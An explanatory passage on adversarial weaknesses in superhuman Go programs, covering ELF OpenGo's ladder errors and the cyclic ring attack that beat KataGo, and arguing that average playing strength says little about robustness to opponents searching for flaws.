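| In ordinary games | Common, and taught to beginners | Very rare |
| What the search must read | Dozens of mostly forced moves | Often fewer than ten moves, with many alternatives |
| Effect of more rollouts | Usually enough once the ladder is on the board | Helpful, but some positions remain unsolved at 1 billion |
| Main repair in KataGo | An exact ladder reading as an input | Extra training positions |

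ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes showed that a superhuman program can lack a skill beginners have, and that more search may reduce such errors without eliminating them. Other, similar weaknesses therefore seemed more likely. But no one could have predicted from the ladder test that large rings would be one of them, or that an attacker could use them to win nearly every game.

KataGo's history shows that fixing one weakness reveals little about others. KataGo receives exact ladder readings and liberty counts as inputs, yet it still lost to the cyclic attack. A routine like the one that reads ladders could easily mark a ring of stones, but the network would still have to judge who wins the fight around it.

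The ring weakness may also vary during training, as ladder skill did. The attacker that beat KataGo's latest network did much worse against a far weaker early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the checkpoint's games against the early version of the attacker, which targeted large groups that usually weren't rings. They think the checkpoint didn't detect the danger, but played so many unnecessary defensive moves that it often saved the group by accident. Testing ELF OpenGo's published checkpoints on pairs of intact and broken rings would show whether its judgement of them fluctuated too.

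### Does losing to a specialist make a program weak?

One could object that every imperfect player would lose to some opponent designed to beat it. The attacker also trained for about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, an advantage no human challenger gets against a champion. The attacker plays ordinary Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it twice, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS.

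The objection is right about average strength. ELF OpenGo's wins against professionals are still good evidence that it plays better than they do in normal games, and KataGo is an excellent tool for analysing those games. The attack shows that strength isn't transitive, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats other players, and those players would easily beat the attacker.

But a human player can also exploit the weakness. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He learned the method from game records, without needing the bot's network or a million practice games.

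These mistakes are also easy for people to learn to avoid. A human champion who lost this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, while a program with a fixed network can lose the same way again. The program's average win rate is a good guide for someone analysing ordinary games, but a poor one for someone who needs it to beat an opponent free to look for its weaknesses.
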